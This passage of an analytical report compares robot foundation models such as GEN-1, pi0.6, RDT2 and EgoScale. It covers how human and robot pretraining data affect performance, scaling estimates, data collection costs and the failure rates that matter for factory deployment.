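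The team also varied the amount of pretraining data, though only in simulation. With 15% of the task data, every increase in pretraining data improved the results, but with all the task data, the last increase made no clear difference. Hernandez and colleagues found the same pattern in language models.

Fine-tuning a pretrained policy can also lower its success rate. On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy succeeded 33.5% of the time, less often than both the single-task policy and the pretrained policy without fine-tuning. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting position. Some of the team's recordings began with the robot standing still, so the cause may be the same as in Cowling's experiment. The team also found that a programming error had put some of the pretraining data on the wrong scale. In a smaller test, the corrected model did better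 under changed conditions, so the main results may slightly understate the value of pretraining.

### Robot data and practice at Physical Intelligence

Physical Intelligence has instead trained its models with robot recordings and practice. Amin and colleagues pretrained $\pi^*_{0.6}$ on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot before any practice on a particular job.

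Each round of practice at folding T-shirts and shorts consisted of 300 attempts split among four robots. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly increased the speed. An attempt could last up to 200 seconds, so a round took at most 17 hours of robot time, or a little over four hours with the four robots working at the same time. Boxes needed much more practice, with 1,920 attempts over two rounds. That many attempts would take 128 hours at 15 boxes an hour, the approximate pace of the robot in the chocolate factory.

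That is over a hundred times as long as GEN-1's hour, mostly because $\pi^*_{0.6}$ had a longer task, which included fetching, labeling and stacking each box. GEN-1 could fold just under 300 boxes in an hour, and $\pi^*_{0.6}$ made between six and seven times that many attempts. GEN-1 learned unusually efficiently from its attempts if Generalist's hour includes all of the robot's practice, but otherwise the two companies may have used similar amounts of practice.

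Physical Intelligence's results depended on the training method as well as the data. When its researchers trained on the same robot data with two other reinforcement-learning methods, the robot folded far fewer clothes per hour. People also had to judge each attempt and reset the scene while the robot practiced.

The company's next model, π0.7, needs no separate training for some of these jobs. Ai and colleagues report that it can use an espresso machine, fold laundry and fold boxes about as well as the specialised models that had practised each job. But its pretraining data included recordings of earlier models at work, some of them trained by reinforcement learning, so π0.7 reuses much of the practice those models had already done. This could benefit a customer who wants a common job done, but it doesn't show how much training the model would need to learn an uncommon one.

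In a test closer to what GEN-1 has to do, π0.7 folded T-shirts on a type of robot it had never used for laundry, having learned the task only on other types. It did as well as expert operators did when they first tried to fold shirts by controlling that robot. By contrast, it needed coaching to load an air fryer. These are only two cases, but they suggest that moving a familiar skill to a new robot may be easier than learning a new task. GEN-1 has to adapt to the robot's body and the particular job at once, and Generalist hasn't measured how much of the hour each one takes.

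Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that lets outside developers upload recordings, fine-tune the company's latest models and run them on their own robots. The company says its newest model needs less data for fine-tuning. Because the developers choose the tasks, their results could show how often a small amount of data is enough.

### Handheld grippers without robot data

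The public model whose pretraining most resembles GEN-1's is RDT2, from Tsinghua University (Liu, Li and colleagues, *RDT2*, 2026). People used about 100 handheld grippers to collect more than 10,000 hours of recordings in over 100 homes and a facility with 50 workstations. The grippers were based on UMI but had stiffer parts and more accurate infrared tracking. RDT2 started from a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters and trained on no robot data.

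The researchers then fitted two kinds of robot arm with the same gripper and camera, and gave the robots simple instructions such as picking up a named object or wiping a table. The objects, rooms and wording were all new to the model. Without fine-tuning, it sometimes completed these tasks on both arms, though the researchers acknowledge that the success rate "is not high". They made 256 attempts at each task, enough for a standard error of about three percentage points.

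10,000 hours of human recordings can be enough for a robot to attempt simple jobs it hasn't been taught, but not to do them reliably. GEN-1 is far more reliable on narrower jobs, with 50 times as much pretraining data, some robot data and reinforcement learning. The comparison can't show how much each of those three advantages contributes, but it supports the idea that much of what a person does transfers to a robot when their grippers match.

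Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned RDT2 on harder tasks and compared it with π0.5, the Physical Intelligence model whose pretraining relied heavily on robot data. RDT2 folded cloth successfully 77% of the time, compared with 36% for π0.5. The rates were 51% and 15% when the cloth was unfamiliar, and 45% and 13% for unzipping. These gaps are much too large to be due to chance in tests of this size.

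The result is stronger evidence for pretraining with the same gripper and camera as the robot than for recording people instead of robots. The robots in the test had the gripper and camera used in RDT2's pretraining, whereas π0.5 had been trained mostly on data from other equipment. The researchers also trained both models themselves, and a team usually knows how to get the best results from its own model, in this case RDT2. They did give the two models similar amounts of fine-tuning. RDT2's main stage processed 4.8 million examples (50,000 steps of 96) and π0.5's processed 5.1 million (20,000 steps of 256), though RDT2 then had a further stage to make it faster.

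### A few hours of robot data as a bridge

A handheld gripper gets in the way of normal work, so Zheng and colleagues at NVIDIA used 20,854 hours of video of people's bare hands. For most of the video, software had estimated the hand positions from the images. Their robot had hands with 22 movable joints, which are much closer to a person's hands than a two-fingered gripper is.

After pretraining, the researchers added a short middle stage. They recorded people and a robot performing 344 tabletop tasks in similar scenes with the same camera arrangement, for a total of about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. The model could use these recordings to learn how human hand movements correspond to the robot's. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the model on each test task, with 100 teleoperated demonstrations for most tasks and 20 for rolling up a shirt.

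Pretraining on human video raised the average completion score by more than 55% compared with training from scratch. It also worked better on most tasks than the middle stage alone, even though its data came from no particular robot and had noisy hand positions. Using both gave the best results. Each result comes from about 20 attempts, ten for each of two training runs, so the average over the five tasks is more reliable than any single task's score.

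The middle stage made the largest difference when robot data was very scarce. In one test, the model scored 0.88 at folding a shirt after a single robot demonstration and 100 human ones, while models without either the human pretraining or the middle stage failed. It scored 0.55 at unscrewing bottles, with one robot demonstration and 100 human ones for each of three bottles. Zheng and colleagues call these scores success rates, but their appendix describes a partial-credit scoring system for the same tests, so 0.88 may not mean that the robot folded 88% of the shirts.

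This is similar to how Generalist's engineers taught GEN-1 to use tools, with many recordings of people doing a job and then a few minutes on the robot. NVIDIA's four hours of robot data, however, served every later task. GEN-1 may be relearning some of the same things about its arms from each hour of task data. If so, recording a few hours of data across many tasks, once for each new robot, could shorten the adaptation to every later job.

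### Human video that helped only after robot pretraining

An experiment at Physical Intelligence seems to contradict Generalist's approach. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) added 3 to 5 hours of human video for each of four jobs to the fine-tuning data for π0.5. Each job included something that appeared only in the human recordings, such as an unfamiliar home or a rule for sorting eggs by colour. Human video made up half of the fine-tuning mixture, and robot recordings of the most similar job made up the other half.

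| Job | What only the human video showed | Hours of human video | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new home | 3 | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new home | 3 | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 3 | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | The sorting rule | 5 | 57% | 78% |

The researchers repeated the experiment with models that had different amounts of robot pretraining. The human video didn't help models that had no robot pretraining, or those pretrained on a quarter of the variety of tasks and scenes. It clearly helped once the model had three-quarters of that variety, and helped most when pretraining also included other types of robot. In the egg-sorting task, no robot recording contained the sorting rule, so broader robot pretraining alone didn't teach the model to sort, but it let the model learn the rule from the human video.

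Kareer and colleagues also looked at how the model represented human and robot recordings internally. With little pretraining, the two formed separate clusters. As pretraining became more varied, the clusters moved closer together, which suggests that the model had begun to represent actions similarly whether a hand or a gripper performed them.

GEN-1's human data helped without any robot pretraining, contrary to this finding, probably because the data were different. Kareer and colleagues recorded bare hands and couldn't reliably tell from the video how far a hand was open, so their model had to learn when to close the gripper from robot data alone. The people who recorded Generalist's data used a gripper similar to the robot's. Kareer and colleagues also had only 14 hours of human data, so their experiment doesn't show what hundreds of thousands of hours would do. But it suggests that a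 company with ordinary video and little robot data can't expect to copy GEN-1.

The study also compared human recordings with a similar amount of data from the target robot, the one that would do the job. The human recordings were nearly as good on the dresser and egg tasks, but the robot data was clearly better for clearing a table. Recordings from a different type of robot arm helped with that task too, but they also fell short of data from the target robot. Human recordings may therefore be about as useful for training as recordings from another kind of robot, which would explain why a short period of data from the target robot still helps.

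### More human data with the robot data held fixed

Changing only the amount of human data is the most direct way to find out what it contributes. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers pretrained five versions of a model with 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 and 7,831 hours of human video. They kept the robot data, simulation data, number of training steps and task demonstrations the same. They then tested each version on real robots, 20 times on each of four tasks that required dexterous hands.

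Both the success rate and a score for partial progress improved with each added quarter of the human data. With 80 attempts per version, any single improvement could be luck, but if human data had no effect, all five success rates would rise in order only about once in 120 experiments. The evidence that the later quarters helped is weaker. The first quarter brought a substantial gain, and if the rest had no further effect, the four success rates that include human data would still rise in order about once in 24 experiments.

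*EgoStudy* shows a much smaller effect. It combined about 353 hours of robot data with up to 1,850 hours of human recordings and tested a VLA and a world-action model, which learns to predict future video along with the robot's movements. As the human data increased a hundredfold, success on simulated kitchen tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the VLA and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the world-action model. Each rate comes from 240 attempts, so the standard error of each improvement is about 4.5 percentage points. Either gain alone could easily be due to chance, and the two together are only moderately convincing.

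On recordings from a real robot, the error in predicting where the wrist would move fell by about 20%. The errors in predicting how the wrist would turn and where the fingertips would go did not consistently improve. In the transfer formula used for language models, the transfer gap therefore seems larger for some parts of a movement than for others. The researchers suggest that this is because human and robot hands differ too much and estimates of finger positions from video are too inaccurate.

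Generalist's simple grippers avoid most of the finger problem, but its robots still have to turn their wrists precisely, for instance to slide a phone into a case. If wearable grippers record rotation more accurately than software can estimate it from video, GEN-1 should learn rotation better than the models in *EgoStudy* did. However, Generalist hasn't published separate errors for position and rotation.

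### What the curves predict for half a million hours

Liu and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models of four sizes, each trained once through the handheld-gripper data. Because every example was new to the model when it arrived, the training error served as a test on unseen recordings. With rounded constants, their formula is

$$L(N, D) = 2.11 + \frac{4375}{N^{0.44}} + \frac{179}{D^{0.225}}$$

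$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens of data. The 2.11 is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The exponent of 0.225 is probably the best public estimate of how quickly this kind of data pays off, since Generalist hasn't given its own. If it applied to Generalist, growing from 270,000 to 500,000 hours would shrink the last term by 13%:

$$\left(\frac{270{,}000}{500{,}000}\right)^{0.225} \approx 0.87$$

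The total error would fall by less, because the other two terms wouldn't change. Halving the last term would take about 22 times as much data. These figures fit the earlier estimate that extra data accounts for only a modest part of GEN-1's improvement over GEN-0. They are rough, though, because RDT2's error measures the probability the model assigned to coded versions of the recorded movements, while Generalist's measures distance.

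The formula also changes smoothly with model size, with its middle term falling from about 0.48 at 1 billion parameters to about 0.20 at 7 billion. This is some evidence against Generalist's idea of a threshold at 7 billion, although a model's abilities can jump without a jump in its average error.

The longest curve for robot performance is still the one from Zheng and colleagues. The average completion score rose by about 0.095 with each doubling of the human video, reaching 0.71 at 20,000 hours. The researchers saw no sign of the gains slowing, but at that rate the score would reach its maximum of 1 at about 165,000 hours, so the curve has to flatten by then.

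Half a million hours is well beyond this point. That much extra data could still help with harder tasks, reduce rare failures or lower the amount of robot data needed, but an average score on five tasks would not reflect these gains once it neared its maximum. The straight part of NVIDIA's curve is still not a sound basis for predicting the effect of Generalist's next half a million hours.

### Data budgets compared

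| Group and model | Pretraining data | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna Robotics, DYNA-2 | Over 1,000,000 hours | Video from the wearer's viewpoint |
| Generalist, GEN-1 | Over 500,000 hours | Wearable grippers |
| Amin and colleagues, $\pi^*_{0.6}$ | Tens of thousands of hours | Many kinds of robot |
| Zheng and colleagues, EgoScale | 20,854 hours, then about 54 in the middle stage | Video from the wearer's viewpoint |
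| Liu and colleagues, RDT2 | Over 10,000 hours | Handheld grippers |
| *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* | Up to 7,831 hours, plus robot and simulation data | Video from the wearer's viewpoint |
| Toyota's team | About 1,695 hours | Mostly robots |

Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2 in August and reported the most data, which it described as about 170 years of waking experience. Skild AI's tests with a single demonstration used up to 100,000 hours of data.

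An hour of video, an hour with a wearable gripper and an hour of teleoperation contain different information and different amounts of work, so ranking the models by hours would be misleading. Dyna has about twice as many hours as Generalist, but its data could contain more or less usable information about movement than Generalist's.

Large public datasets also shrink when researchers clean them. *EgoStudy* began with about 18,000 hours of raw human video and kept about a tenth. It removed clips with unusable images or unreliable hand tracking and cut the rest into complete actions. Training on the cleaned clips gave lower errors than training for the same number of steps on the uncut recordings. Companies rarely say whether they measure their totals before or after such cleaning, which could change a total by more than the gap between two competitors' totals.

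Toyota's study suggests that variety in the training data also matters. The public robot data it used came from laboratories with different equipment, yet adding it improved results on new tasks when there was little task data. *EgoStudy* reports that a model given human data from only one source had errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as high as a model given a similar amount from several sources. That comparison is hard to trust because the paper is inconsistent about whether the single-source model also trained on robot data. If it didn't, the missing robot data could explain most of the gap.

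### Agreements, conflicts and mismatched tests

In every study here that varied the amount or variety of pretraining data, increasing either generally improved the results, whether the data came from robots or people. The studies of human data differ mainly in how much robot data they needed alongside it. RDT2 attempted simple tasks with none. Zheng and colleagues needed four hours of shared data to teach a task from one robot demonstration, and Kareer and colleagues needed a large and varied robot dataset. More robot data is needed when the recording equipment is less like the robot, which suggests that Generalist's choice of gripper may matter as much as the size of its dataset.

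The studies also disagree about finger data. *EgoStudy* found that more human data didn't improve the prediction of finger movements, while Zheng and colleagues found that finger data was essential. When they pretrained on wrist movement alone, their robot grasped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. The disagreement may come from how each team represented the fingers. *EgoStudy* used fingertip positions, which Zheng and colleagues also tried but found unreliable because small errors in position produced impossible joint angles. They got better results by converting the person's hand pose into the robot's joint angles before pretraining.

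Success rates can't be compared across laboratories. Toyota's team made its tasks hard, aiming for success about half the time, because that makes differences between policies easiest to detect. Generalist chose to show jobs on which GEN-1 reached 99%. The same policy could score 50% in Toyota's kind of test and 99% in Generalist's. Several of the other results are scores that include credit for partial progress, and time limits differ or are unpublished.

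Differences in hardware also make the models' scores hard to compare. A hand with 22 joints can do things that a two-fingered gripper can't, but it also has many more ways to fail. Folding a box with grippers is so different from unscrewing a bottle cap with fingers that a higher score on one is almost no evidence of which model learned more from its data. Even on the same cloth-folding task, the gripper gave RDT2 an advantage over π0.5.

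## Costs and deployments

Pretraining moves much of the cost of teaching robots from individual tasks to one large shared dataset. Generalist paid for half a million hours of data once and adds only new recordings for each task, while a laboratory that trains a separate policy for each task pays for a full dataset each time. Whether pretraining saves money depends on how many tasks use the shared dataset and how much data each would have needed without it.

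### How many tasks it takes to pay off

Suppose a task needs 550 hours of robot data without pretraining and one hour with it. Pretraining then saves 549 hours of robot data per task, so it takes about 910 tasks to save as many hours as the 500,000 in the shared dataset. But people recorded those hours with wearable devices, which cost less to use than robots. If an hour of wearable data costs a tenth as much as an hour of robot data, the savings cover the cost of the dataset after about 91 tasks.

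The 550 hours are only an illustration, borrowed from GEN-0's robot trials, in which the models with that much task-specific data also had pretraining.

This calculation also leaves out recordings of people doing the task itself, which took up to 80 hours per job in Generalist's tool project. Including them, the number of tasks needed is

$$n = \frac{rP}{B - h - rH}$$

$P$ is the number of shared pretraining hours, and $r$ is the cost of a wearable hour as a fraction of the cost of a robot hour. Without pretraining, each task needs $B$ robot hours. With pretraining, each task needs $h$ robot hours and $H$ hours of human recordings. The table uses $h = 1$.

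| Robot hours per task without pretraining | Human hours added per task | Tasks to pay off if wearable and robot hours cost the same | Tasks to pay off if a wearable hour costs a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 0 | About 910 | About 91 |
| 550 | 80 | About 1,070 | About 92 |
| 5 | 0 | 125,000 | 12,500 |
| 5 | 80 | Never | Never |

If wearable hours are cheap, 80 more of them per task add little to the total when pretraining saves 549 robot hours, but they matter a lot when it saves only four. The lower rows assume that pretraining cuts the data needed by a factor of five, the top of the range that Toyota's researchers estimated. In the last row, even if a wearable hour costs a tenth as much as a robot hour, the human recordings cost as much as eight robot hours, so every task loses money.

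These figures ignore computing costs and assume that a policy without pretraining needs no human recordings. They also assume both methods reach the same success rate, which probably biases the comparison against pretraining, since a policy without it may never reach 99% on some jobs. Generalist can also reuse its recordings in later models, as it did from GEN-0 to GEN-1, although each new model needs its own training run.

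The same formula gives a less favorable result for another 500,000 wearable hours. When a task already needs only one robot hour, more pretraining can save at most that hour. If a wearable hour costs a tenth as much as a robot hour, the extra data would take at least 50,000 tasks to pay off. That would fall to about 5,600 tasks if the data also removed the need for 80 hours of human recordings per task. Shorter adaptation alone is therefore a fairly weak reason to keep collecting data at this scale, and making robots more reliable or able to do jobs they can't do now is a much better one.

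### What an hour of recording costs

Generalist hasn't published what it spends on an hour of data, but figures from other groups make it plausible that the cost is a tenth of what teleoperation costs.

*What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, by the newsletter author insidecm, estimates the cost of teleoperated data in China from figures that two robot makers, AgiBot and Leju, disclosed. AgiBot's data factory has at least one operator for each robot. A busy station recorded about 200 clips a day, and clips in the company's public dataset average 10.7 seconds, so a shift produced about 36 minutes of data. At that rate, an hour of usable data costs 265 to 416 yuan in wages and 473 yuan in wear on the robot, for a total of 740 to 890 yuan, or roughly $100 to $130.

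Across the whole facility, the average robot seems to have produced only 6.6 minutes of data a day, because robots also break down, wait for repairs and stand idle while people rebuild the scenes. This raises the estimate to between 3,990 and 4,800 yuan per hour of data, though it would be lower if AgiBot had collected more data than it disclosed. The data sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, so insidecm suspects some of these factories lose money.

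Wearable devices remove the cost of the robot, which is more than half of the total even at the busy station. According to *HandUMI* (2026), a pair of UMI grippers costs $742, or about 74 cents an hour if they last for 1,000 hours of recording.

Recording people also takes less labor than teleoperating a robot. For *RoboPaint* (2026), trained operators collected 100 successful demonstrations across six tasks with each method. Teleoperation took 2.57 times as long for simple picking and placing, and up to 5.33 times as long for harder jobs such as folding clothes and clearing a table. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (Lee, Jang et al., 2026) used software to turn videos of people into videos of a robot doing the same task, then estimated the robot's movements from them. Policies trained with this data did as well as policies trained on teleoperation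 alone, for about a third of the collection cost. Both studies used robots with fingers, which are harder to control remotely than simple grippers, so the savings may be smaller for Generalist's kind of robot. For grippers, Robotics Center's *ALOHA vs UMI*, a vendor's guide, gives 20 to 60 demonstrations an hour by teleoperation and 60 to 100 with a handheld device.

An hour of wearable data would cost about 7% to 19% as much as a teleoperated hour, based on dividing the Chinese labor cost at the busy station by *RoboPaint*'s ratios and adding the cost of the grippers. In the 550-hour example, the shared dataset would then pay for itself after roughly 70 to 170 tasks. These estimates assume equal wages and leave out shipping, uploading, checking the data and any fees to partner firms.

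Wages are higher in the United States. Robotics Center's *Why Cost Transparency Matters* estimates that a teleoperator there earns $20 to $50 an hour, and that benefits and taxes add 30 to 40%. The full cost is therefore $26 to $70 per hour worked, which yields less than an hour of usable data. Even if Generalist paid its wearers $50 an hour, probably far too high for a worldwide workforce, half a million hours would cost $25 million.

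Needing less robot data could save a customer a lot of money, but data is only part of the bill. At the busy station's lower cost, 550 hours of teleoperated data would come to about 407,000 yuan, or close to $60,000, and one hour to about $100. Deployment also requires buying the arms, designing the workstation, supplying the parts, connecting the robot to the rest of the line and testing it. Sacra, a company that researches private businesses, describes Generalist's early contracts as closer to integration projects than to standard software subscriptions. If all this other work cost $100,000, cutting the data from 550 hours to one would lower the total by about 37%, and by a smaller percentage if the other work cost more.

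### One failure every 20 minutes

A robot that folds a box in 12.1 seconds and succeeds 99% of the time fails, on average, once every

$$\frac{12.1 \text{ seconds}}{0.01} = 1{,}210 \text{ seconds} \approx 20 \text{ minutes}$$

At a 99% success rate, GEN-1 would attempt about 2,380 boxes in an eight-hour shift and fail at about 24. At 99.9%, it would fail about once every three and a half hours, and at 99.99%, about once every 34 hours. Barry told Automated that GEN-1 showed only glimpses of commercial use, saying "99% is not 99.99%".

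How much the 24 failures matter depends on how long each one stops the work. Castellanos told Mitchell that a factory can't have its line stop every five minutes because of a gripper, but a two-minute stop to replace a finger would be fine. If a worker needed two minutes to clear each failed box, one robot would take up 48 minutes of that worker's shift. The same worker could look after several robots, so they might still save money.

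Ten such robots would work badly on a production line where they depended on one another. One of them would fail about every two minutes of running time, and if each failure stopped the whole line for two minutes, the line would be stopped about half the time. Buffers between the robots would let the others keep working while someone cleared the fault.

Unnoticed failures can cost more than stoppages. A robot that detects that it has dropped a flap can try again or call for help, but a badly folded box that goes unnoticed may reach a customer. The cost of a failure also depends on the object. A spoiled sheet of cardboard costs very little, but a robot packing phones at GEN-1's speed would fail two or three times an hour, and some of those failures could damage a phone.

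Faster robots also fail more often per hour at the same success rate. At GEN-0's 34 seconds per box, a 99% success rate would mean one failure every 57 minutes. The faster robot still produces more good boxes, but it needs attention almost three times as often.

A missed grasp that the robot corrects by itself delays the work by a few seconds, and nobody has to step in. The useful measurements for a factory are therefore how often a person has to intervene and how long each intervention takes. Generalist's 99% figures give a rough idea of how often people would have to intervene, but they don't measure how long it would take.

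### Customers, trade shows and investors

Generalist set out to test its models on jobs that people already pay for. Barry told Automated that partners gave the company their exact tasks, and sometimes their own parts, and that it brought them in-house to train and test its models. This is a better test than an invented demonstration because the company can't make the job easier by choosing more convenient parts. The tests still take place in Generalist's building, where its engineers can keep everything adjusted. In April, Barry said some partners were excited about how close their tasks were to deployment, which suggests that those robots were not yet doing the job for the customer.

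Generalist gave early-access partners access to GEN-1 on the day it announced the model, but didn't name them. At the Automate trade show in Chicago in June 2026, it ran two live demonstrations, in which Universal Robots arms folded cardboard boxes and Flexiv arms repaired robot vacuums. Mitchell quotes a post in which the company said visitors were most impressed by how the robots recovered when something went wrong. The demonstrations are good evidence that Generalist's models can run different makers' arms in front of an audience, but Mitchell doesn't report how many boxes or vacuums the robots finished, or how often someone had to help.

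In August, Generalist was still deciding how to sell its technology. Castellanos described some customers who want the hardware and the model together, and others who already own robot arms and want only the model. Quick adaptation is probably more valuable to the second group, who can use the model on their existing equipment, though they may have to do more of the integration themselves.

Generalist named no customer using GEN-1 in production when it announced the model, its June funding or GEN-1.5. It also hasn't published throughput or failure figures from a customer's site. The investment firm 8VC wrote of "remarkable early commercial traction" in *Announcing our Investment in Generalist*, but an investor has a reason to be positive, and the phrase could mean either paid trials or robots in daily use. Skild AI, a competitor, appears to be further along. The Next Web's *The “GPT moment”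 for robots is already here* (2026) reports that its models already power hundreds of factory machines. This shows that customers are willing to install such systems, but the figure doesn't measure how often the machines need help.

After its $400 million round in June, Generalist raised about $200 million more by late August, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Generalist lève 200 M$ pour accélérer les cerveaux dans la robotique*. The funding shows that investors expect the company to do well, but it isn't evidence that its robots already work reliably for customers.

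### Why deployed robots don't automatically supply data

Robots at work could eventually supply much of the data that Generalist now pays people to record. About 140 robots, each running two eight-hour shifts five days a week, would match the 11,000 hours a week that wearers recorded between November and April. The robots' recordings would also come from their own arms and include real failures.

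In practice, the poor warehouse connections that Barry described to Automated would limit many of them. If robot recordings are as large as Generalist's wearable ones seem to be, each hour of recording would take about ten hours to upload even at ordinary home internet speeds, so the backlog from a robot working two shifts would grow every day.

One workaround is to save only the footage around failures. A robot with a 99% success rate would fail about three times in an hour of folding boxes. Keeping 30 seconds around each failure would leave 90 seconds of recordings, which would upload in 15 minutes at the same speed. But the robot would have to detect its own failures, and training on them would also require some successful attempts for comparison.

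Customers also have little reason to supply data unless, as Barry proposes, it quickly improves their own robot. Short adaptation makes this more practical. If a few minutes of new recordings can correct a fault overnight, the customer can see the result the next day, rather than waiting what might be months for the next pretraining run.

A robot that asks for help could give customers a similar reason to take part. *Data centers to factory floors* (Stevens, 2026) describes Walden Robotics, co-founded by two of UMI's designers, as building factory robots that keep learning in deployment and ask for help when they need it. A worker's answer could benefit the customer immediately by getting the robot moving again, and also become a training example.

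In June, Generalist said that its cycle of customer data and better models was "beginning" to take shape, but it didn't say how many hours of data customers had supplied. Even many hours might add less to pretraining than they appear to, because a robot folding the same box 300 times an hour produces far less varied data than people working in thousands of homes and workplaces. Such data would probably do more to make that robot reliable at folding boxes than to shorten the model's adaptation to a different job for the next customer.
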